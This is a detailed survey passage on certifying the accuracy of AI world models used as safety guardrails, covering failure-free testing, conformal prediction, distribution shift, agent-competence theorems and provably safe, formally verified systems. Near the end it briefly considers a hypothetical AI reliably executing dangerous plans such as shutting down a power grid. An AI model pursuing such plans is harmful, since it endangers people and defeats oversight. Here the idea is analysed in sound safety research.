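Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, that predictive accuracy alone does not show that a system is safe. The error rate a developer reports for a world model depends on who chose the plans in the test. A rate measured on random or human-chosen plans does not apply to the plans that a planner selects after 9,000 attempts. The relevant test uses the planner's final choices at the full search budget it will have in use, and has to be repeated if the planner later gets more computing time.

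## Bounds from testing

To guarantee with 99% probability that 1,000 predictions in a row are right, a developer needs a model that is wrong at most once in 100,000 steps. The most direct way to support such a figure is to run the model many times and compare its predictions with what happens. This method does not require understanding how the model works inside, so it suits a network with billions of parameters as well as a short equation. However, confirming a very low error rate takes a very large number of trials, and the result holds only if those trials resemble the situations where people will use the model.

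### Trials without a failure

Suppose a model's predictions are wrong at a true rate *p*. The chance that *n* independent test predictions are all correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to exp(−*np*) when *p* is small. This falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. So if all *n* predictions are correct, the developer can state with 95% confidence that *p* is at most about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

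A rate of 0.00001 therefore takes about 300,000 trials without a single failure. A test that allows one failure takes about 474,000.

The calculation assumes the trials are independent and come from the same mix of situations as later use. It also assumes the model stays the same, so the count of trials starts again whenever the developer retrains it. The tester also has to notice every wrong prediction, which requires measurements more accurate than the tolerance.

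The requirement that trials be independent is easy to overlook. The hospital robot makes a prediction every half-second, or 300,000 in about 42 hours. For much of that time it is following the same few people down the same corridor, so misjudging one nurse may produce ten wrong predictions in a row. If the developer instead counts each meeting with a person as one trial, and the robot meets 200 people a day, reaching 300,000 trials takes about four years. A fleet of 1,000 robots could finish in a day and a half, but so short a test might miss rare events such as fire drills.

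World models are easier to test than most safety-critical software in one respect. The robot's scanner can check each prediction half a second later, so testers don't have to wait for an accident. But the test bounds only the average error rate, and the formula for a whole plan requires a bound that holds after every possible history.

### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered flight-control software, which is typically required to have at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing that software meets this requirement takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one computer.

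Butler and Finelli also examined two ways of shortening the test. One is to extrapolate from the falling failure rate as programmers find and fix faults, but they found that this still takes far too much testing. The other is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and use the majority output. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, and they fail independently, both fail together only once in ten billion hours. But nobody can show by testing that failures this rare are independent, because that requires measuring how often both versions fail together, which takes as long as the original test. The same objection applies to treating agreement among several neural networks trained on the same data as proof that their output is correct.

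Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation did the calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers were causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A company would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its self-driving cars are no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving at 25 miles an hour, day and night, would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. The company would need about 8.8 billion miles to estimate the death rate to within 20%.

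Developers can reduce the number of trials, often greatly, by testing mostly in simulation and concentrating on difficult situations, which produces far more failures per hour of testing. But to convert the results into a failure rate for ordinary use, they need to know how common each difficult situation is. The simulator is also a world model, so its own errors need a bound.

A company with a large fleet can therefore reasonably aim to certify a rate of one wrong prediction in 100,000 by testing, if its fleet meets the full variety of situations in the operating domain. Testing cannot certify a rate of one in a billion unless the model stays unchanged for about a lifetime.

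### Conformal prediction, step by step

The trials above start from a fixed tolerance, such as 0.3 m, and measure how often the model's error exceeds it. In conformal prediction, the developer instead chooses an acceptable miss rate and calculates the tolerance from the data. For the hospital robot, the procedure has four steps.

1. Train the world model, then freeze it.
2. Collect *n* new cases that played no part in training. For each one, record the distance between where the model predicted a person would be and where the person was. These are the calibration errors.
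3. Choose a miss rate α and sort the errors from smallest to largest. Take the error in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up to a whole number. This is the quantile, *q*.
4. For each new prediction, claim that the person will be within *q* of the predicted place.

With 99 calibration cases and a miss rate of 5%, *q* is the 95th smallest error. Suppose it is 0.22 m. If the next case comes from the same source as the other 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It has at most a 5% chance of being among the five largest, so it is no more than 0.22 m with probability at least 95%.

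This argument works for any network and any distribution of errors, though a poor model produces a large *q*. The only essential assumption is that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that they would be just as probable in any other order. Independent draws from one fixed source are exchangeable. The assumption fails if the developer tunes the model on the calibration cases, or if conditions have changed since those cases were collected.

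The number of cases limits how small the miss rate can be. The position in step 3 must not exceed *n*, because there is no larger error to choose, so *n* must be at least 1/α − 1. A miss rate of 5% requires at least 19 cases, and a miss rate of 0.001% requires at least 99,999. With fewer cases, the only value of *q* that guarantees the miss rate is infinity, so the robot has to allow for the nurse being anywhere.

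With 99,999 cases, the promised miss rate is only an average over all the calibration sets that the developer might have collected. With this many cases, *q* is the largest error in the calibration set, so a set that happens to contain no large errors makes *q* too small. The chance that the true miss rate exceeds 0.00001 is about 0.99999^99,999, or 37%. To reduce this chance to 5%, the developer needs about 300,000 cases, the same number as for failure-free trials.

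### From one step to a whole plan

The method can be extended over a plan in two ways, and recent work on learned world models includes an example of each. *Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) bounds the error of each step and divides the permitted failure rate equally among the steps. If a plan of *T* steps may fail with probability δ, each step is allowed a failure rate of δ/*T*. For the twenty-step bound of 99.99%, that is 0.000005 per step, which requires at least 199,999 calibration cases. The software then has to work out how the one-step errors add up along the plan.

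The alternative is to treat a whole trajectory as one case and record only its largest error. A single quantile then bounds the error at every step at once, including errors that build up from one step to the next. The 99.99% bound requires only 9,999 cases, but each is twenty steps long, so the total amount of data is almost the same.

Kim, Yuceel and colleagues (2026) took this second route in *JEPA-Shield*, where a car and a tractor with a trailer had to park in simulation without hitting anything. They used LeWorldModel (LeWM in the previous section) and trained a second network to convert its abstract predictions into positions and headings. They calibrated the combined error of the two networks. This is the right error to calibrate, because the guardrail depends on the final position in metres.

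Errors are larger at later steps, and errors in metres can't be compared with errors in degrees. Kim and colleagues therefore divided each error by the largest one seen in training for the same step and coordinate. They computed the largest scaled error for each of 1,000 calibration trajectories and, for a miss rate of 5%, took the 951st smallest as *q*. Multiplying *q* by each divisor gives a tube around the predicted path. The planner accepts a path only if every position in the tube is safe and the vehicle can still brake to a stop within it.

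Each of the three settings had 96 test scenarios. The vehicle parked successfully in 84.4% of the car scenarios, 82.3% of the trailer scenarios and 99.0% of the scenarios in a photorealistic car park, and it broke no safety rule in any of the 288. With the whole safety check switched off, 34.4% of the trailer runs were unsafe. The margin did not reduce parking success with the trailer, which fell from 82.3% to 72.9% when Kim and colleagues kept the check but removed the tube.

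By the rule of three, 288 runs without a violation put the 95% upper limit on the chance of a violation at about 1% per run, for the same mix of scenarios. The theorem's guarantee is much weaker. It allows each plan a 5% chance of leaving its tube, and the vehicle makes a new plan every 0.2 seconds. One trailer manoeuvre lasted 25.4 seconds, or about 127 plans, so adding up the 5% chances gives a bound above 100%. The proof therefore covers only a vehicle that carries out one plan to the end, whereas the tested vehicle replanned throughout.

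The theorem also assumes that obstacles stay still and that the software never underestimates how much space they take up, and it covers the vehicle's position only at the end of each 0.2-second block. Its most demanding condition is that the plan the software selects must be exchangeable with the calibration trajectories. Kim and colleagues state this condition, but their calibration trajectories came from recorded actions of an expert or controller. The trailer's planner instead sampled 3,840 candidates at each cycle and favoured those with the lowest predicted cost. Such a wide search tends to find plans for which the model's predictions are wrong, so there is reason to doubt that the condition holds.

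Nath and colleagues make the same assumption for each step of their plans. They support it by collecting calibration data from runs with many different starting points and goals, which is sensible but doesn't prove that the assumption holds for the planner's choices. Their results are still encouraging. In a simulated task where a robot arm had to move a cube without raising its gripper above 9 cm, their planner obeyed the limit in 33 of 35 runs (94%). Versions that planned with the same model but without error margins obeyed it in 25% to 31% of runs. However, two violations in 35 runs are compatible with a true violation rate as high as 17%.

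### Why an average guarantee cannot cover every situation

The conformal guarantee holds only on average across situations, so the misses may cluster in emergencies. A hospital would prefer a guarantee for each situation, so that the nurse is within the stated distance with 95% probability whatever the robot sees.

Without further assumptions, a method that controls the miss rate at every point must return a trivial, and therefore useless, prediction set when the situation is described by continuous quantities, according to the review of the field in *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025). Vovk, in *Conditional Validity of Inductive Conformal Predictors* (2012), and Lei and Wasserman, in *Distribution-free Prediction Bands for Non-parametric Regression* (2014), proved versions of this result.

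The corridor example shows why. The robot's situation includes exact positions and speeds, so the same situation almost never occurs twice. However much data the developer has, it will contain practically no calibration cases for a nurse who is exactly 3.127 m away and walking at 1.313 m per second. A second world could be identical except that nurses jump sideways in a tiny region around this situation, and the data would almost certainly look the same in both worlds. A method that has to be right in both must therefore allow for this jump and every other imaginable one, so its prediction set grows to cover everything.

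Real nurses have limited speed and acceleration, and a small change in the situation usually leads to a small change in what they do. If a developer can justify such a limit, the impossibility result does not apply. The justification has to come from physics or other knowledge about people, because the test data cannot establish the limit.

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) explores guarantees that are stronger than an average over all situations but weaker than a guarantee for each one. One option is to require the miss rate to hold in every sufficiently large group of situations. Suppose that emergencies account for 2% of the robot's encounters, and the developer wants to be sure of missing at most 5% of them. Without separate calibration on emergencies, the developer has to lower the overall miss rate to 0.1%, since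 all the misses could be emergencies. The developer could instead calibrate on emergencies alone, which takes only 19 cases for a 5% miss rate. For a miss rate of 0.001%, the hospital would have to record 99,999 emergencies.

### When conditions change

Distribution shift occurs when the mix of situations in which people use a model differs from the mix in which it was tested. Exchangeability then fails, and the guarantee weakens by an amount that depends on the shift. Suppose at least 99% of situations in use follow the old pattern and the rest are new. If the developer calibrated the model to a miss rate of α, its miss rate in use is at most α + 1%. In general, the miss rate rises by at most the total variation distance, which measures the gap between the two mixes.

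If 1% of situations differ from the test conditions, a guaranteed miss rate of 5% becomes 6%, which is tolerable. But a guaranteed rate of 0.001% may rise to just over 1%, which is a thousand times worse. To keep it below 0.002%, the developer would have to show that no more than one situation in 100,000 differs from the test conditions, which is about as hard as establishing the original error rate.

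The guarantee weakens less if the shift only changes how often familiar situations occur. Suppose emergencies rise from 2% to 10% of encounters, and no situation becomes more than five times as common. The miss rate can then grow at most fivefold. If the developer also knows how much the frequency of each situation has changed, they can weight the calibration cases to match and restore the original guarantee. Neither the fivefold limit nor the weighting applies to situations that never occurred in the calibration data.

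Data from a real place also tend to drift over time, and one hour resembles the next. In *Safe Urban Traffic Control via Uncertainty-Aware Conformal Prediction and World-Model Reinforcement Learning*, Chandra, Navneet and colleagues (2026) deal with this in traffic forecasts by leaving a six-hour gap between calibration and test data. If the influence of past traffic fades exponentially, their theorem limits the share of misses over a long run, with an allowance for whatever influence remains. Their method also adjusts its margins during use, a technique covered in the section on detecting failures. They describe the error bounds on their world model as verified, but the figure they compute is only an average over held-out data.

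Kim and colleagues' parking tests show a large drop in performance under distribution shift, though for a network that chooses actions directly and makes no explicit predictions. They took a three-billion-parameter robot-control network from Nvidia and trained it further on parking. It succeeded on 100% of the car scenarios it had seen in training, so testing on those alone would have found no failures. On new car scenarios, it succeeded in only 15.6% of runs, and 77.1% of runs were unsafe.

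### Accurate predictions without the underlying law

One reply to the problem of new situations is that a large model learns the laws behind its data, and these laws hold everywhere. Newton's law of gravitation, for example, works for planets nobody has observed yet. If a network trained on enough data recovers such laws, its accuracy in tests would indicate its accuracy elsewhere.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this idea by training a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, to predict planets' next positions in orbits simulated with Newton's laws. It predicted orbits accurately, even in planetary systems it had not seen. They then trained it further, on a small amount of data, to output the gravitational force on a planet. That should have been enough if the network had organised its knowledge around Newton's law,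 but its force predictions were poor. The formula that best fitted them made no physical sense and changed with the sample of planetary systems.

Their method for detecting this is more general. They adapt a network to many small artificial datasets, each consistent with a known set of rules, and examine its predictions for cases it has not seen. A network that has learned the rules should treat two situations alike if they are equivalent under those rules. Networks trained on the board game Othello also did badly on this test. They tended to treat positions as alike when the same next moves were allowed, even if the boards were different.

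An error bound can hold within the tested range even if the network has not learned Newton's law. Kepler predicted planetary positions very well from geometric patterns, and a bound on his errors would have been valid within the range he had checked. But Vafa and colleagues' result removes an argument for extending a bound beyond the tested range, because a network that predicts orbits almost perfectly may fail on a closely related question, and its score on orbits does not show whether it will.

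Benchmarks of physical prediction show how far general models have been from the accuracy that a guardrail needs. For Physics-IQ, published in January 2025, Motamed and colleagues filmed real events such as collisions and flowing liquids, gave video models the opening seconds, and compared the models' continuations with the real footage. On a scale where two recordings of the same event score 100, the best model scored about 30, and realistic-looking videos were no more likely to be physically right. IntPhys 2, which researchers at Meta published in June 2025, tests whether models can tell possible events from impossible ones. Most models scored near 50%, which is chance, while people were almost always right. Newer models may well do better on both benchmarks. But even a perfect score on IntPhys 2 would only show that a model recognises impossible events, and the hospital robot needs a measure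 of the model's error in metres.

In 2026, Kim and colleagues tested LeWorldModel, which predicts in an abstract representation, by giving it a picture of the desired parking position and letting it plan towards that picture. It succeeded in 97% to 100% of cases when the goal was about a metre away, in 30% to 33% at 2.4 m, and in at most 21% at 4 m. The cases at each distance also differed in other ways, so distance may not explain the whole decline. The results still illustrate why a benchmark score needs a stated operating domain.

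### What an agent's competence implies about its model

A developer can also test how well a system reaches its goals and infer from the results how accurate its knowledge of the world must be. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem that allows this inference. The theorem applies even to an agent with no separate world model, because one can be recovered from the agent's choices.

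The method asks the agent to choose between two goals. Suppose a robot can press a button to open a ward door, and the door opens within half a second with unknown probability *P*. An experimenter asks the robot to press the button 100 times during its work and achieve one of two goals. Either the door opens within half a second at most 70 times, or it does so more than 70 times. The robot's first action must show which goal it has chosen. If the robot is good at reaching goals, it picks the likelier one. The experimenter then repeats the question with 71, 72 and so on, and can estimate *P* to within a few percentage points from the number at which the robot switches goals.

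In the theorem, *n* is the largest number of sub-goals in a sequence that the agent can handle. The agent's failure rate δ means that for every goal of up to that length, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If *P* is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the recovered estimate differs from it by at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

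For *P* = 0.5, *n* = 100 and δ = 0.1, the estimate is within about 7.5 percentage points. The bound tightens as the goals get longer, so an agent that succeeds at long tasks must encode accurate knowledge of the world in its behaviour. Richens and colleagues also show that an agent that pursues only immediate results need not have any such knowledge.

The formula gives a much weaker bound for rare events. If an action has a 0.00001 chance of causing an accident, the same agent's estimate can be wrong by about 0.00047, or 47 times the true probability. To reduce the error to the size of the probability, the agent would have to handle sequences of more than 220,000 sub-goals. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that agents need not learn rare transitions, but these often matter most for safety.

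The theorem also makes the strong assumptions that the environment has finitely many states, that its probabilities never change, that the agent sees the complete state, and that every state is reachable from every other. The last assumption excludes irreversible events. A robot that knocks over a patient cannot return the world to its state before the fall, so the theorem does not cover the outcome the guardrail is meant to prevent.

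Some of the theorem's conditions can be relaxed. The original proof assumes that the agent never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that do, as long as δ is below one half, and to environments that the agent sees only in part. In Richens and colleagues' experiment, with 20 states and 5 actions, the agents broke the theorem's condition by failing completely at some goals. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, though a few individual estimates could still be badly wrong.

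### Certifying one transition at a time

A single failure rate for all goals is a lot to ask of an agent. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, prove that any imperfect agent which chooses its actions from the current state alone will fall below any fixed standard on some sufficiently long goal. They therefore certify individual transitions, such as the step from a locked door to an open one. For each transition, they construct goals whose best possible success rate depends only on that transition's probability, and check whether the agent's choices on those goals fit it. If they do, and δ is below one half, the estimate differs from the true probability by at most

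1/(2(*n* + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δ*P*(1 − *P*)/(1 − 2δ).

With the same values as before, *P* = 0.5, *n* = 100 and δ = 0.1, the limit falls from 7.5 to 3.7 percentage points, and the agent no longer has to be good at everything. For rare events, however, the new formula is weaker than the old one. At *P* = 0.00001 it allows an error of about 0.006, or 600 times the true probability. Lu and colleagues compared the formulas numerically only for probabilities between 5% and 95%, a range in which their formula does well.

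They also tried the method in a simulated maze with 625 positions. When they placed a key and a door at certified transitions, the agent consistently fetched the key and opened the door. When they placed a pen and paper at uncertified ones, it often went round in circles. So the certificates distinguished places where the agent's knowledge was reliable from those where it was not.

The certification procedure needs the true transition probability, or a very good estimate of it, as an input. Lu and colleagues suggest getting this from a simulator, recorded data or targeted measurements. For a rare accident, the measurements would again take hundreds of thousands of trials, and a simulator would need its own error bound. The procedure can check an agent's knowledge against established facts, but it does not supply new ones. Lu and colleagues accept this limit and say their certificates apply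 only to transitions that someone can verify in a trusted test environment. In an open world, where a hospital may buy a new kind of bed or a visitor may bring a dog, the list of states is incomplete, and nobody can certify a transition to a state missing from it.

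## Bounds from physical law and formally checked models

Tests bound a model's errors only in situations like the ones tested, but the laws of physics also hold in untested situations. A robot with strong brakes, moving at speed *v* on a floor where its tyres have a friction coefficient μ, can stop within *v*²/(2μ*g*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At 1 m per second, with μ at least 0.3, that distance is at most 17 cm. This bound is the same at night, in an emergency, or when something unexpected is in the corridor.

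The developer still has to measure μ. If someone spills water and μ falls to 0.1, the stopping distance grows to 51 cm. But measuring a tyre's grip on a dozen kinds of floor is much easier than recording every situation in which the robot might have to brake. Some proposals for safe AI would extend this method from brakes to the whole world model.

### A cart and its intervals

Dalrymple and colleagues put such models at Level 4 of their scale, which requires a proof that the model is a sound abstraction of physical law, so that its possible outcomes always include the real one. To write this in symbols, let *X* be the set of exact states and *f* the exact dynamics, which takes each state to the next. Let *A* be a set of simplified states with its own dynamics *g*, and let *a* be the relation that links each exact state to the simplified states that describe it. The condition is

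*f* ⨟ *a* ⪯ *a* ⨟ *g*,

where ⨟ means "followed by". On the left, the exact system takes a step and someone then simplifies the result. On the right, someone simplifies first and the simplified model takes the step. The sign ⪯ requires everything on the left to be included on the right. In the original definition, *f* and *g* return probability distributions. The example below leaves probabilities out, so *g* returns a list of possible next states.

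Suppose a cart rolls along a straight track. Its exact state includes its position, tyre pressure and battery charge. An engineer proves from the mechanics that the cart moves between 0.45 m and 0.55 m in each half-second step, whatever the tyre pressure and battery charge. The simplified model ignores the tyres and battery and records only which 10 cm interval of the track the cart is in. Interval 0 runs from 0 to 0.1 m, interval 1 from 0.1 m to 0.2 m, and so on.

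A cart in interval 0 ends its next step between 0.45 m and 0.65 m, so *g* lists intervals 4, 5 and 6. For example, a cart at 0.07 m that moves 0.5 m ends at 0.57 m, which is in interval 5, one of the three listed. The proof covers all such cases at once because each step raises the interval number by 4, 5 or 6.

After 20 steps, the list runs from interval 80 to interval 120, or from 8 m to 12.1 m. This range always contains the cart, but it is wider than necessary because the model rounds outwards to whole intervals at every step. With intervals of 1 cm, the range shrinks to between 9 m and 11.01 m, so a prediction of 10 m has a certified error bound of about 1 m. A finer grid would hardly narrow the range further, since nearly all of it comes from the cart's uncertain speed.

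The finer grid also has ten times as many intervals. That adds little computation for one cart on one track, but a model that divides each of five quantities into 1,000 intervals has 10¹⁵ combinations. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge the "immense computational complexity" of building and verifying such models. They suggest stacking approximate models, as scientists do when they treat a fluid as molecules, molecules as atoms, and atoms as elementary particles. Each layer then needs its own proof that it is a sound abstraction of the layer below.

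### Provably safe systems

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) makes the broadest claim for this approach. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that people can precisely model the behaviour of physical, digital and social systems as formal systems, then define guardrails that limit which actions are possible. An AI that nobody understands could still be useful, because it would have to supply a proof that each action it recommends is safe.

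The proposal relies on the fact that checking a proof is much easier than finding one. An AI might search for weeks and produce a proof of a million lines, but each line has to follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Tegmark and Omohundro, say a program of a few hundred lines can check that. People therefore have to trust the checker and the assumptions, but not the AI.

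The method already works for some well-defined machines. In 2015, Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues published a formal verification of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They used the equations of motion to prove which instructions are safe in which positions, and compared these with the instructions ACAS X gives. Their proof assumes that the aircraft work properly and that pilots follow the advice.

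Dalrymple and colleagues cite estimates that about 25% of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and that better engineering theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. This is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that a proof based on bridge-building rules would be enough if an AI designed the bridge. Engineers wrote those rules for designers who want the bridge to stand. A search over millions of designs for the cheapest one that satisfies the rules may find a weakness in them that no human designer would have used, just as planners find errors in learned world models.

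### Certifying a network that solves an equation

Most of the world models discussed so far are neural networks, and it is possible to prove physical error bounds for some small networks. A physics-informed neural network takes a time and a place as inputs and returns a physical quantity, such as the temperature there at that time. Developers train it to satisfy a known equation, and the residual is the amount by which it fails to do so at a given point.

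*Efficient Error Certification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Eiras et al., 2023) describes ∂-CROWN, a method that bounds the residual over the whole region at once. Testing the residual at a million points would leave the gaps between them unchecked. ∂-CROWN also bounds how far the network departs from the required starting and edge values.

Such methods enclose each part of the network between straight lines. A common building block returns its input if that is positive, and zero otherwise. If the input *x* can be anywhere from −1 to 1, the output lies between 0 and (*x* + 1)/2. These lines are easy to add and multiply through later layers, but they are loose. At *x* = 0, they allow any output from 0 to 0.5, although the true output is 0. Splitting the range at zero removes the looseness, because the block is exactly a straight line on each side. ∂-CROWN extends these straight-line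 bounds to the rates of change in physical equations, which earlier versions did not bound.

Eiras and colleagues certify the residual, not the error in the solution, and the two can differ greatly. Suppose a cup of tea is *u* °C warmer than the room, and *u* shrinks at a rate of 10% per minute, so that d*u*/d*t* = −0.1*u*. A network starts from the correct temperature and has a residual of at most 0.01 °C per minute. Its error after *t* minutes is then at most 0.1 × (1 − exp(−0.1*t*)) °C, which never exceeds 0.1 °C.

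Suppose instead that a chemical reactor is overheating and the difference grows at 10% per minute. With the same residual, the limit becomes 0.1 × (exp(0.1*t*) − 1) °C, which is about 40 °C after an hour. Old errors shrink as the tea cools but grow in the reactor, so the same certificate is reassuring for the tea and nearly useless for the reactor. Turning a bound on the residual into a bound on the prediction takes a separate argument about how errors grow or shrink under the equation.

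Even then, the certificate bounds how far the network's prediction is from the equation's solution, not from the tea's actual temperature. If someone adds ice, the network may still solve the cooling equation perfectly but predict a temperature that is badly wrong.

### The size of the networks

Physics-informed networks are usually small. Raissi and colleagues, who introduced the method in its current form, used a network with eight hidden layers of 20 units, or about 3,000 parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), for a standard equation of one-dimensional flow. Verification tools can handle larger networks if the property to prove is simpler. The 2022 International Verification of Neural Networks Competition included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. The tools had to show that small changes to a given image would not change its classification.

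General world models are even larger. Nvidia's Cosmos models, released in January 2025, have up to 14 billion parameters, about 100 times as many as VGG-16 and more than four million times as many as the flow network. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that even a model with a few billion parameters is far beyond what formal tools can usefully verify. He maintains Hypothesis, a popular tool that tests software on automatically generated inputs. He says he likes formal verification but thinks many papers promise too much.

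The difficulty depends on the number of inputs as well as the number of parameters. The flow network has two inputs, time and position, so a verifier can divide the range of each into 100 pieces and check 10,000 boxes. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. Dividing the range of each in half gives 2¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ boxes, too many to check separately, so a verifier has to cover enormous regions in each check, which gives looser bounds.

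A video model also has no equation to check its predictions against. We can calculate a residual for the tea from its cooling law, but nobody has a formula for the correct next frame in a video of a hospital corridor. A tool might prove that a slightly brighter image changes a nurse's predicted position by at most 2 cm, but that stable prediction could still be wrong.

Hatfield-Dodds also points out that computers do not calculate with real numbers. In the 32-bit format that many networks use, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216, because the format cannot represent 16,777,217. He warns that a proof that treats these numbers as real ones can be irrelevant to the actual network. This seems easier to solve than the problem of size. Software can round every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so that the interval contains the exact result. However, this rounding widens the intervals,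 and the widening can accumulate over the many operations in a deep network.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest avoiding some of these problems by replacing networks with ordinary software that is easier to verify. Other AI systems could write the software or extract it from a trained network. Hatfield-Dodds supports this where it works, but he doesn't expect explicit programs to outperform machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. He expects some networks, with their risks, to remain in use for those tasks.

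### Unknown rules and unknown starting conditions

A proof based on physical law depends on those laws being correct. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), warned that a safety proof might become irrelevant the next time physicists revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that physics is unfinished, but that we have good reason to think current theories are completely accurate in certain domains. They cite the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues that known physics covers everything in ordinary human experience. His claim applies below about 10¹¹ electronvolts, roughly ten billion times the energy of a chemical bond, and away from places such as black holes.

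The reply to Goertzel is convincing for fundamental physics. Einstein's theory of gravity replaced Newton's, but bridges designed using Newton's theory remained safe because the two theories make almost identical predictions about bridges. The safety specification can also require the system to stay within the range where its theories have been tested.

The fundamental laws do not directly give us usable rules for a liver or a brake pad. Engineers measure a brake pad's friction rather than derive it from quantum theory, then use a formula that fits the measurements over a certain range of temperatures and speeds. A model built from such formulas is not yet a sound abstraction of fundamental law, because nobody has proved the steps from the law to the formulas. The model may still support a good error bound, but part of the evidence for that bound then comes from tests.

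*Request for areas of confusion about AI safety and formal physics* (Omohundro, 2024) describes a planned document explaining how engineering models combine fundamental physics with experimental data. Jobst Heitzig, a mathematician, replied that one can only prove things about a formal model, and that since every model is wrong to some extent, it is unclear what the apparent guarantee ensures. For the cart, the proof guarantees that the range is right if the cart moves between 0.45 m and 0.55 m per step, and engineers can test that condition. Heitzig's objection is stronger where nobody can state or test such a condition.

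The gap is widest in biology. Hatfield-Dodds criticises a proposal by Tegmark and Omohundro that DNA synthesis machines should have to prove that the DNA they make is safe for humans. He says this would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He adds that researchers recently discovered RNA in the human gut that assembles itself into rectangles, and that hardly anyone has any idea what it does.

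Even with complete physical laws, a prediction needs a starting state, as Dalrymple and colleagues note in a footnote. For example, whether a molecule is toxic depends on what human cells contain, which nobody can deduce from physics alone. Dalrymple and colleagues propose to infer the missing facts from data and include the remaining uncertainty in the model, which the next section discusses.

The amount of missing data can be enormous. In 2024, researchers at Harvard and Google published a 1.4-petabyte map of a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole. A map of the whole brain at the same resolution would take up about 1.4 million petabytes, and it would show the brain's structure but not what each cell was doing.

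Computation is another limit. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a bacterium with an artificially reduced set of genes. Although it is one of the simplest living cells, they had to model molecules and reactions because following every atom would have taken far too long. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them much larger, and a drug may take years to show its effects.

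### Designing machines that are easy to check

Supporters of provable safety have a good reply to part of this. Engineers can choose designs that are easy to verify, so they do not need to verify every possible machine. A proof also does not always need a detailed simulation.

Suppose a weight slides without friction on the end of a spring of stiffness *k*. The total energy *E* is the energy of motion plus the energy stored in the spring, ½*kx*², where *x* is the distance from the resting point. Since *E* stays constant and the energy of motion can't be negative, *x* can never exceed √(2*E*/*k*). With half a joule of energy and a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre, the weight always stays within 10 cm of its resting point. The proof needs no time steps, so no errors build up, and friction only shrinks this range. Such arguments can work even in chaotic systems, where long-range forecasts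 of the exact motion fail.

This bound holds only if nothing adds energy to the spring, so an engineer might build in a motor too weak to add any. The bound also gives only a range of positions. Whether that is enough depends heavily on the specification chosen, and it is enough for one such as "the weight never hits the wall".

The same is true of DNA machines. Dalrymple and colleagues list among the easier goals a machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens. The machine could compare each order with a list of forbidden sequences, and a proof would have to cover the comparison and the hardware but not the human body. This screening would not protect against a new pathogen that is missing from the list. They also describe a much harder goal, verifying that the risk of harmful uses of any given sequence is below a set limit. This requires a model of how molecular structure causes disease.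 Hatfield-Dodds's criticism applies mainly to this harder goal.

The hardware must also match its description, because error-free software can still fail when a memory chip behaves differently from its digital model. In a Rowhammer attack, for example, a program reads certain memory cells so often that electrical disturbance changes the contents of neighbouring cells. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore adopt Tegmark and Omohundro's idea of building up from simple parts, such as sensors and processors, each with a physical proof that it meets its specification. The parts would also reveal tampering, and some would erase their secret keys if opened.

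This would also help with the practical difficulty of confirming that a machine matches its design. A customer can check a proof about the design on a laptop, but the proof doesn't cover the physical machine. Someone has to inspect the wiring, and tamper detection helps only if the factory built the machine correctly. A certificate for a physical machine therefore includes evidence about manufacture and maintenance as well as the mathematics.

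### Whether a dangerous AI would show that accurate models exist

Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would need accurate predictions. The argument is plausible for the plans the AI chooses, but it does not extend to all plans. Suppose the AI correctly predicts the outcomes of 1,000 out of a million possible plans and knows which ones they are. If it chooses only from those 1,000, it can succeed every time even though its model is wrong about 99.9% of plans. A guardrail that is the only protection, however, has to judge correctly any plan that anyone might submit. The theorem on agents' competence in the previous section likewise requires success on every goal up to a given length, not only on goals the agent selects.

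An AI may also succeed while being wrong about the side effects. A plan to shut down an electricity grid can work even if the AI doesn't know which hospitals have backup generators. Its success shows that it can predict the shutdown, but a safety specification would also cover what happens to patients. An AI that receives feedback can also correct its mistakes along the way, while a verifier has to approve an irreversible action beforehand.

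A defender could answer that a verifier doesn't need an accurate prediction for every plan either, because it can reject any plan that goes outside the area where the model is certified. If the AI proposes only plans that it understands well, that area might not have to be very large. This is a reasonable way to build a system, but it requires a proof that the model is accurate within the area and a reliable way to recognise when a plan leaves it, neither of which the AI's record of success provides.

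### Every safety method makes assumptions

Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that every safety method relies on beliefs about the world. They add that if nobody can model the world well enough to ensure that a system meets a specification, presumably nobody can ensure it by any method.

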